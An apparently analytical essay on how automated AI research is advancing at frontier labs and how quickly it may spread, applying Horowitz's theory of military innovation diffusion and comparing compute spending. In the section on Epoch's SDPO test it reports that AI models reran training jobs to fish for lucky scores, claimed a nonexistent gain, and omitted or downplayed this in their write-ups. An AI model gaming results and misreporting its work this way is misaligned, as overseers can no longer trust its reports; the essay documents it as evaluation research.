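# How quickly automated AI research will spread among labs and states

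## What automated AI research is and how far it has come

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development (R&D), from writing code to choosing experiments. Researchers have long used a weak form of it, programs that search for good settings for other programs, but the current scale is new. Since about 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the frontier developers (the companies whose models are among the most capable in existence), have handed more and more of the daily work of building their next models to the models they already have. Close observers disagree about how far this has gone and whether it has made AI progress faster. The answer matters beyond those companies because, if AI systems help a company build better AI systems, its lead could keep growing unless others can adopt the same methods soon after.

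### How developers build a frontier model

A trained model is a long list of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. To build one, developers first gather and clean huge quantities of text, code and other data. In pretraining, thousands of specialised chips process that data while a training program gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. In post-training, developers show the model example answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards successful attempts. They then test the model's skill and safety. All of this takes compute, the computing power used to train models, run experiments and operate finished models.

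Most AI research happens around the big training runs. Researchers try an idea for a better training recipe on a small model, compare it with the existing recipe, and use it in a main run only if the gain holds up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs during training, and merge successful ideas into a core run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest, so speeding up one step may do little to speed up the whole process.

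Epoch AI, a research group, has mapped AI research into over sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI used the map to sort what its researchers' coding agents produced in 2026. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output. Several OpenAI teams had been holding office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

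### Three degrees of automation

Arguments about automated AI research often go wrong because people use the phrase for quite different arrangements.

With an **AI assistant**, a person does the research and asks a model for help with a piece of code, an error message or a paper. That was the usual arrangement until early 2025.

With **AI agents under human direction**, a person picks a task and describes it to an agent, a model that can use tools and keep going over many steps. The agent writes the code, launches the experiments, fixes what breaks and reports back, and the person judges the outcome. The Decoder reported a fairly advanced case, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a loosely worded prompt.

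**Full automation** means that AI systems run the whole research process, including choosing what to study and judging whether a result is worth building on. No company has announced that it has achieved this.

Automated AI research can lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. This also comes in degrees, since the process can move slowly while people still do much of the work. Companies often use "full" recursive self-improvement to mean that a model designs its own successor without human help.

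Epoch AI has a finer scale, which Anthropic has adopted. It runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where no person intervenes. At AL4, an AI system completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise.

### How much of the work AI systems do now

One common yardstick comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This is the model's time horizon. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gave the leading figure for each year:

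| Year | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 (High) | about 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, which does not mean it can replace a person for a day and a half. Horizons have since become harder to measure. R&D World reported that one METR estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider the number robust, but it did conclude that the model could not fully automate AI R&D. In November, METR's evaluators reported that newer models' capabilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and were still getting harder to measure (Kinniment,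 Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

The companies' own figures measure the actual work more directly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Contributors also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though this does not mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, found that if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, every standard economic model implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output. The result depends heavily on that assumption, and AI systems may well write longer or less useful code than people do. Some of Kwa's colleagues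 disagree with the conclusion.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" about 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate instances of Claude assigned the automation level. An obvious weakness is that Claude graded its own share of the work, so the graders may share the blind spots of the system they were grading. This weakness is less likely to explain the increase since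 February, at least if Anthropic applied the same method to both dates.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to usage data published with the announcement, by mid-August its research organization was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human work, whereas before June the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. Running time is a poor measure of what the agents accomplished, and the figures on supervision are more informative. Over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed a person to step in at least once.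 That fits the word "intern" fairly well and puts OpenAI in the middle degree, agents under human direction.

### Where the agents fall short

Tests by outsiders have mostly asked for something harder than an intern's work, namely a new idea that holds up.

Epoch AI's test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), is the most carefully controlled of them. Epoch picked a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. It then chose two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours (GPUs are the chips used to train AI models), no internet access, and a strong existing method as the baseline, and asked it to invent something better. Epoch then compared the models' gains over the baseline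 with SDPO's.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. That fell to 15 percent after Epoch adjusted for the method's much slower training and excluded improvements that came only from reruns. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model reported a gain. Both models had rerun near-identical training jobs until chance produced a better score, and both acknowledged in their transcripts that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. A human therefore has to check everything, which uses up some of the labour that the agents save.

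The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but neither matched the original. Astra scored best, by rebuilding part of SDPO without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after some bad experiments. Fable 5 also fell short of the original when Epoch gave it the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea is a bottleneck, as well as having one.

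A fair objection to the comparison is that SDPO is an idea that worked. Human researchers also have many ideas that fail, and they rarely write those up, so a typical researcher with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched SDPO either. Epoch's result is good evidence that these models cannot reliably produce a publishable advance, but weaker evidence about how their work compares with a typical researcher's usual output.

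Kirgis and colleagues took a different approach to the same question in July 2026. They gave frontier agents the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute for each. The papers' original authors then graded the results. The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. Two papers is a tiny sample, and the authors may have been harsh on rival answers to their own questions, though they were surely among the best-informed judges. The study's main value is its choice of task. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study, earlier evaluations had found agents making progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, which is not the case for much of AI research.

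More recent models have not closed the gap on everyday work. In November 2026, Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch's own operations and graded the output by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are nearly level on Epoch's benchmark index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying which findings mattered. These are failures of judgement, the part of research that OpenAI's staff still do themselves.

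### Whether progress has sped up

AI systems could do a quarter or even most of the work without the field moving any faster, if the remaining human steps or the supply of compute limit the pace. Public and private evidence conflict on whether AI is speeding up the field.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. As of August 2026, Epoch's benchmarks showed no acceleration.

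Anthropic's trend is steeper. The main outside check on it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small METR team reviewed data on internal models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at about twice the earlier pace since October 2025. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team also tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The uncertainty is large. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 times when the data include other labs' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, the kind on which agents do best.

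The disagreement with Epoch's straight line arises partly because METR saw models that Anthropic had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that, with public models alone, one could conclude that progress jumped once with Anthropic's Mythos and otherwise kept its old rate, but that this conclusion fails when the internal models are included. The drop to 1.4 times is harder to interpret. Anthropic may have automated more of its research than its rivals have, or some of its doubling may reflect a good year for the company.

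If the doubling is real, the effect on researchers must be much larger than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked through why. (Cotra is at METR but took no part in the assessment.) A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, two in all. To reach four units while compute still contributes one, better methods have to contribute three. Under other reasonable assumptions the methods need to improve about 2.5 times as fast, and Cotra uses a range of two to three to be safe. But finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. In the simplest model the two matter equally:

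rate of improvement in methods = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If compute for experiments keeps growing on its earlier trend, doubling the pace of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Even more labour is needed as researchers use up the easy ideas and good ones get harder to find. Cotra roughly guesses that effective labour has increased tenfold by now, and Anthropic staff have informally put their own gain at about twelvefold.

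Those calculations depend on the assumption about experiment compute, which Tadepalli (2026) disputes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not explain the speedup, but experiment compute is separate. Tadepalli uses a similar formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute, and finds that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half when research compute grows in step with AI's help. One could reply that the extra compute is an effect of AI, because AI made it worth buying. But a rival with equally good models and far fewer chips would still get only part of the speedup.

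On balance, Anthropic has probably sped up, though the factor could be well below or above two. AI is an important cause, but its exact share remains open. The company wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it sets at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Cotra reads METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but said those models had plausibly already passed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

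Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Other parts of the gain are already publicly available through Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic sells. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had to speed up a model-training script using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as the others got in eight.

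## How money and organization govern the spread of military innovations

Anyone who pays for Claude Fable 5 can get some of the speedup that Anthropic's own researchers get, but adopting a new way of working usually takes more than buying the tool. Michael Horowitz gives the example of the aircraft carrier in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). The British navy invented the carrier in 1918, but because it was the best in the world at battleship warfare, it saw carriers mainly as a way to launch spotter planes for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as mobile airfields that could attack on their own. This use of carriers transformed naval warfare in the Second World War, and the British navy fell behind.

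Horowitz had already built a general theory to explain outcomes like this one in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). An actor that wants to adopt a military innovation needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organization that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. Horowitz calls this combination adoption capacity. His theory explains what limits adoption but does not address why some states want an innovation more than others do.

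### How Horowitz measures the two requirements

Horowitz's theory covers only major military innovations, which he defines as "major changes in the conduct of warfare" that matter to leading militaries and help them turn capabilities into power more efficiently (quoted in the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*). The innovation is normally a practice, such as carrier warfare, rather than the carrier itself.

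Each military innovation has a demonstration point, when a first mover's action gives everyone else a reasonable idea of what the innovation can do. For nuclear weapons, that was the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945. Others then start to respond, and adoption often follows an S-shaped curve in which a few risk-takers go first, the majority follows, and stragglers come last. How far and how fast the innovation spreads depends on its financial and organizational requirements.

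**Financial intensity** is the amount of resources an actor must mobilise to adopt an innovation. Most of it is the unit cost of the hardware. Civilian uses lower it because commercial buyers pay for development and commercial sellers spread the technology across borders. In the nineteenth century, demand for fast freight helped build dense railway networks around the world, so no army could keep a lasting advantage in railways. Stealth technology has no such civilian market and has been unusually hard to copy.

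**Organizational capital** is an organization's ability to change itself. Horowitz calls it "a virtual stockpile of change assets" and locates it in doctrine, education and training. Nobody can observe it directly, so he uses three indicators:

- *Critical task focus* is how an organization understands its job. The US Army in Vietnam identified its job with overwhelming firepower and used body counts to measure success, which made it slow to learn counterinsurgency. An organization that thinks about its goals more broadly finds it easier to change methods.
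- *Experimentation* is how much an organization spends on trying out new ideas. For states, Horowitz takes this from budget data.
- *Organizational age*, for a state's military, is the time since a change of regime or defeat in a major war. Horowitz borrows the idea from the economist Mancur Olson. As organizations get older they add layers of approval, and their senior people owe their standing to skill in the old methods. Defeat can sweep much of this away.

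Horowitz wants to take these measurements just before the innovation appears, so that he doesn't infer capacity from success. To estimate how much organizational capital an innovation requires, he looks at how much its first mover had. This seems weak to me, because the first mover may have been far more flexible than the innovation required, and each innovation has only one first mover to check.

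### What each combination predicts

Higher requirements of either kind mean slower spread and fewer adopters, but they favour different actors. Expensive innovations suit states that are already rich and powerful. Innovations that require reorganization can hurt those same states, because the routines that made them good at the old way of fighting get in the way of the new one. In a 2010 interview, CNAS's *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A*, Horowitz said that costly innovations "help the rich get richer", while organizational change favours "newer and more nimble actors". (CNAS is an American security think tank.)

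First-mover advantage, the benefit of adopting before one's rivals, also lasts longer when an innovation demands more reorganization. The four combinations of cost and reorganization look roughly like this. The entry for low cost and little reorganization follows from the theory's logic, since Horowitz's book has no case of it.

| Money needed | Reorganization needed | Predicted spread | Who gains | Case |
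|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Slowest, with very few adopters | A first mover that can both pay and change, for a long time | Carrier warfare |
| High | Low | Limited mainly by cost | Rich incumbents | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Limited mainly by organization | Newcomers | Suicide terrorism |
| Low | Low | Fast and wide | Nobody for long | None |

Horowitz rates his remaining case, battlefleet warfare, as medium on both.

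Horowitz adds that the threats a state faces, its geography, its domestic politics and its knowledge of an innovation affect whether it tries to adopt the innovation. Success then depends on the state having more money and organizational capital than the innovation requires.

### Who adopted, and when

Very few states managed carrier warfare. After the United States and Japan had shown what carriers could do, the Soviet Union tried for decades to copy them and failed. By 2018, China had been working on carrier operations for two decades and, according to Horowitz, was only beginning to become competent at them. Carriers are expensive, but it is harder to get a crew to launch and recover aircraft while coordinating with the rest of the fleet.

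Nuclear weapons were extremely expensive but required much less reorganization. The United States had them in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. All five were major powers, as the theory predicts. The cost then fell as information spread and more scientists gained nuclear experience, which let poorer states acquire the weapons. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* also reports Horowitz's point that a state can pay for a nuclear programme gradually and end up with a militarily significant weapon, which is not true of a carrier. Even a crude bomb is enormously powerful. North Korea has the bomb despite having one of the world's poorest economies.

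**Battlefleet warfare** changed in 1906 with HMS Dreadnought, a British battleship whose main guns were all big. It was so much better than earlier ships that existing fleets looked obsolete, including Britain's, which was the largest. Germany started far behind but had fewer old ships to rebuild or abandon. Its first dreadnoughts entered service in 1909, and it gained on Britain for a while. Horowitz treats the torpedo boats and submarines of the same period as a separate innovation.

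Suicide terrorism is Horowitz's example of an innovation that is cheap but organizationally demanding. The usual estimate for the materials of one bomb is $150, but the organization has to recruit and train differently, justify the tactic to its members and accept losing some of them. Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite group, began its campaign in November 1982, when it was new and had no settled way of operating. The Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, whose insurgency started at about the same time, carried out 191 suicide attacks by 2003. Hamas probably learned from Hezbollah after Israel deported several hundred Hamas members to Lebanon in 1992. Older and more experienced groups held back. Fatah, the leading Palestinian faction, adopted the tactic only during the second intifada, after 2000, and the Basque group ETA never did.

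Al-Qaeda needed more than money and flexibility. It had funds, weapons and committed members in the mid-1990s, and as a young group it was flexible, but it still sent operatives to study with Hezbollah before its 1998 attacks on the US embassies in East Africa. Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), concludes that groups needed tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up from those who already have it. He calls it direct diffusion when one group trains another, and indirect diffusion when a group imitates what it has seen from a distance.

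### What states do when they do not adopt

A state that learns of a major innovation need not copy it. It can try to counter it, as most navies that worry about carriers have done by buying submarines and anti-ship missiles, which cost much less than a carrier fleet. It can ally with other states against the leader (balancing) or with the leader itself (bandwagoning). Many states that could have built nuclear weapons relied on American protection and accepted obligations to the alliance in return. South Korea started a nuclear programme and abandoned it under that protection. Allies can also share the technology and know-how, so some adopt the innovation sooner. A state can instead become neutral and stay out of the contest.

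Terrorist groups have fewer choices than states. They are always fighting a government, so they cannot become neutral. Most are too small to protect one another, and they rarely need to counter another group's tactics. Horowitz therefore assumed that all of them had reason to consider suicide bombing, and this assumption became one of his critics' main targets.

### The dispute over suicide terrorism

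So few countries adopted carrier warfare that Horowitz had to rely on case studies and simple counts, but he could test the spread of suicide terrorism statistically. He took 233 terrorist groups that had made more than one attack and killed at least one person, 41 of which had adopted suicide bombing, and used logistic regression to estimate how various factors changed the odds of adoption. In the simplest model, each additional year of a group's age was associated with about 6 percent lower odds of adoption. With controls for motives, region and links to al-Qaeda, the figure was about 5 percent.

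Age mattered mostly among religiously motivated groups. Such a group's estimated probability of adopting was between 50 and 60 percent in its first five years, then fell to 27 percent by year fifteen and 15 percent by year twenty-two. For other groups, the probability never rose above 7.5 percent, and its decline with age was not statistically significant. Horowitz argues that religious networks carried the know-how, so flexibility was of little use to groups outside them.

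In *The spread of military innovations* (2014), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli reanalysed the case and found that it did not support the theory. Horowitz answered in January 2015 on H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for scholars of diplomacy and security, and Gilli and Gilli replied in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015).

Gilli and Gilli first object that age is a poor measure of flexibility. Clayton Christensen, the business scholar whose term "disruptive innovation" Horowitz uses, wrote about the troubles of large firms, and his examples include young firms that failed to adapt and old ones that succeeded. Gilli and Gilli therefore used size and found that it had either no effect on adoption or a positive one. If size measures rigidity, Horowitz's theory predicts a negative effect. Horowitz replied that his theory draws on a much wider management literature than Christensen and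 gives no reason to expect a link between size and suicide bombing. He added that their size categories were too coarse, since one ran from 100 members to 1,000. Gilli and Gilli pointed to a footnote in his original article, where he wrote that size may be negatively correlated with adopting disruptive innovations but that the data to test this were lacking.

The complaint about coding is more damaging. Horowitz calculated age by subtracting a group's founding year from 2006, even if the group had disappeared long before. A group that formed in 1983 and lasted one year counts as 23 years old. The variable therefore records when a group was founded, and 18 of the 41 adopters were founded after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Those groups may have been flexible because they were young, but they may also have formed to fight in a war where suicide bombing was already common. Horowitz answered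 that the theory's core prediction concerns the difference between groups founded before 1981, when the tactic had not yet appeared, and those founded later. He also tried another measure of age and dropped groups that had disappeared before 1987. But the two generations would also differ if later groups had simply seen more suicide attacks.

Gilli and Gilli also argue that Horowitz treats every group that did not adopt suicide attacks as unable to adopt them. They propose that groups turn to suicide attacks when the enemy is hard to hit by ordinary means, which they measure by the number of armoured vehicles per hundred enemy soldiers. When they included this measure, the effect of a group's age was not significant at the 5 percent level in seven of nine models. Horowitz objected that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, which have little to do with tanks,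 and that the vehicle data stop in 2001. The proxy is crude, though Gilli and Gilli find that about three-quarters of suicide attacks hit security or political targets, which are usually well guarded.

I think the critics are right about the statistics. Horowitz's regression cannot separate inflexible groups from groups that were founded too early or did not want the tactic. Organization may still matter, and Gilli and Gilli do not claim otherwise. In separate work, they found that organizational difficulties slow the spread of drone warfare. Better evidence for the theory comes from actors that clearly wanted an innovation but tried and failed to adopt it, such as the Soviet navy with its carriers.

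The reviewer for the Yale Review of International Studies makes a similar criticism of the whole book. Organizational capital is defined so loosely that an analyst may end up inferring it from the outcome, and a state that really wants a weapon can spend far more on it, as North Korea did. The reviewer also thinks Horowitz sets the bar for carriers too high by counting anything short of an American-style carrier group as a failure to adopt, including France's smaller carrier, the Charles de Gaulle. This criticism matters for AI because most organizations that use AI agents for research will automate only part of the work.

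### Horowitz on AI

Horowitz considers AI an enabling technology, more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon. His 2018 article dealt with narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. He noted that his theory needed adapting because it was designed for mature military innovations, and AI was not one yet.

He described two possible futures. In one, military uses of AI grow out of commercial ones. Companies around the world have reasons to copy each other's advances, so many countries can follow quickly and nobody keeps a lead for long. In the other, the most important uses come from secret military research, which is harder to copy, so early adopters gain more. Computing power could favor either outcome. A finished algorithm is software and easy to copy, but training it takes a lot of hardware. If only the wealthiest companies and countries can afford that hardware,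 AI could further strengthen those that are already powerful.

Organization matters in both futures. A program that labels drone footage fits into existing air force jobs. Replacing a few expensive fighters with swarms of cheap drones would threaten the pilots who run the air force, so leading militaries may resist the more valuable change. Horowitz warned that the United States could repeat Britain's experience with the carrier.

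Horowitz's later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, argued more firmly that AI would spread quickly. It held that AI, as a general-purpose technology, should offer limited first-mover advantages in most areas, and that learning that somebody has built an algorithm for a task helps competitors build their own. Horowitz made two exceptions. Specialized military algorithms, such as those that help commanders manage a complex battle, could bring much larger first-mover advantages because the research behind them would probably be secret. A general algorithm that could work in many domains and write other algorithms "would give a first mover a substantial advantage". In 2018 he had thought it unlikely that one country could get so far ahead with such a system that others would not catch up in time.

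Automated AI research is much closer to that general algorithm than to the image classifiers of 2018. Today's agents write software across many fields, and one of OpenAI's models has already post-trained another. But Horowitz imagined a breakthrough by a single company or country, and at least two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have moved into this kind of research at about the same time. Even if the exception for general algorithms holds, there is reason to doubt that either has a long lead. In a more recent ChinaTalk interview, *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz still described AI as a general-purpose technology and "not a specific widget", and thought it a mistake to look for AI's equivalent of the nuclear weapon.

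### Ding on diffusion and invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks people pay too much attention to who invents things. His testimony to a US Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), distinguishes *innovation capacity*, the ability to produce new breakthroughs, from *diffusion capacity*, the ability to spread and use them across an economy. The two usually go together, but when they don't, he expects diffusion capacity to better predict long-run growth. He points out that observers who counted the Soviet Union's scientific achievements overestimated its technological strength.

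Ding applied this to China by sorting the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries, into innovation capacity and diffusion capacity. China's average rank on innovation capacity was 13.8, close to the American 11.9, but on diffusion capacity it was 47.2, compared with 26.9 for the United States. He also counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China in 2020–2021. These counts are old for such a fast-moving field, and a single conference paper is a low bar for a university, but they do measure how widely AI research is spread across universities, which tallies of star researchers miss.

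Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that general-purpose technologies such as electricity affect militaries broadly but only after a long delay. They expect a wide base of AI engineers to matter more than star researchers, because someone has to adapt general models to many specific uses. Their argument partly conflicts with Horowitz's fast-spread scenario, since basic AI capability could cross borders quickly while useful military applications take many years.

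Ding says his argument is mainly about economic growth and has less bearing on military power. It is strongest when a technology's benefits come from millions of users, but with automated AI research, a handful of companies can both invent the method and use it, and they can gain from it long before it reaches the rest of the economy. A country could have a "diffusion deficit" and still have one company near the frontier. So I would use Ding's argument to judge which countries will get rich from AI, and be more careful about using it to judge who will build the strongest models.

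### How well the theory fits automated AI research

The division between money and organization also applies to automated AI research, which costs money and requires people to change how they work. An established research group whose senior staff built their careers on doing experiments by hand may well resist, for the same reasons battleship admirals did. But automated AI research also differs from the innovations Horowitz studied in ways that affect the predictions.

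Most of the adopters of automated AI research are companies. Applying Horowitz's theory to them is less of a stretch than it sounds, because he took much of it from business research, including studies of disk-drive makers and the semiconductor industry. His three indicators are harder to transfer. A company has no change of regime or lost war from which to date its age, and research spending does not distinguish between companies whose whole business is research. Critical task focus seems the most usable. Companies that don't adopt also have different options from states. They can build their products on a rival's model, which resembles an alliance, or leave the frontier race, but I can't think of a good commercial equivalent of the anti-ship missile.

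A small laboratory can buy access to a frontier model today, whereas no navy could rent a working carrier group. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a paper on how businesses use AI, argues that since frontier models are broadly available, differences in results must come from each organization's capacity to absorb them. This is plausible for ordinary businesses but goes too far for AI research, where companies also differ in how much compute they have for experiments, and the leaders use internal models that they have not released. Renting a model therefore makes it cheaper for a laboratory to start, but it must still pay to keep up with the leaders.

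**The method of AI research keeps changing.** Horowitz's theory works best when there is a clear demonstration point and a stable practice to copy. Carriers already fit it less well, since they changed a great deal over the decades. Claude's role in Anthropic's research grew so much between February and September 2026 that a rival copying the February practices would have had an obsolete method by September. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, rivals now reproduce AI advances in months or even weeks, where earlier technologies took years or decades. That mostly applies to ideas and algorithms. Working practices may take longer to copy, and even a fast follower can stay behind if the leader keeps improving.

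**Automated research, unlike an aircraft carrier, may supply some of the skill needed to adopt it.** AI agents can write infrastructure code, explain an unfamiliar codebase and fix broken experiments, and OpenAI's staff now rely less on colleagues for that kind of help. This should lower the organizational requirement over time, especially for newcomers, much as the spread of nuclear knowledge lowered the cost of a bomb. But Epoch AI's tests showed that the help is uneven, and a newcomer would still need people who can tell a real gain from chance variation between runs.

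## What automated AI research costs in money and computing power

Newcomers also need money, and how much depends on what they want to achieve. At the low end, what Horowitz calls financial intensity is close to zero, since one person can rent a single chip and leave an agent running experiments on a small model overnight. At the high end, Anthropic, whose staff use agents in most of their research, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

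### Where the money goes

Experiments take most of the compute in AI research. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, and only about a tenth of that paid for the final training runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to test runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs accounted for 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40 percent of the company's estimated training cost comes from one video model whose compute Denain and Wu had to guess.

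Finding the recipe for a model therefore costs much more than its final run. Denain and Wu point out that a follower who already knows which ideas work could skip much of the search. Such a company would spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai doesn't, and two companies are too few to show whether followers generally do.

Running the AI researchers is the newest cost, and the one outsiders know least about. An agent that works on a coding task for hours calls the model repeatedly. Quartz (2026) reported a Stanford finding that such tasks use about 1,000 times as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) as ordinary chat and questions about code. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of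 Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote this figure but think the share is probably still low compared with staff and experiments. They found almost no public data on its size.

Staff cost less than chips at the companies whose accounts allow a comparison. Epoch AI has broken down the 2025 spending of three developers, here in millions of dollars:

| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, January–September | Z.ai, January–June |
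|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for R&D | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | (counted under staff) | 86 | 48 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

Anthropic's column is the least certain because it comes from press reports of the company's projections. Salaries also differ widely by country: junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, but between $100,000 and $200,000 at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Lower salaries save a Chinese company money, but staff are the smaller part of its costs.

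Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Renting turns the construction cost into a running cost, so a developer can grow without first raising the money to build a data center.

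Very little of this spending is one-off. A developer pays for a final training run once per model, but each generation costs more than the last. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Experiments get larger as models do, because researchers need to know whether an idea works near full size. Spending on agents is the most flexible, because a laboratory can run ten this week and none the next.

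### The gap between companies and between countries

Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. The figures in the table agree, with the two Chinese companies' spending coming to about $620 million when scaled up to a full year, compared with Anthropic's $6.8 billion. Their spending was probably rising during the year, so this may exaggerate the gap a little. The gap in compute for R&D alone is about sevenfold, because Anthropic uses much more of its compute to serve customers. The R&D gap is a better measure of who can automate research, though a company with many customers can also move chips from serving them to research.

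The American leaders are much closer to one another. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates each developer's compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. The median estimates for the end of 2025 were within a factor of three of each other, at 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's superintelligence lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide enough that DeepMind may have been ahead of OpenAI.

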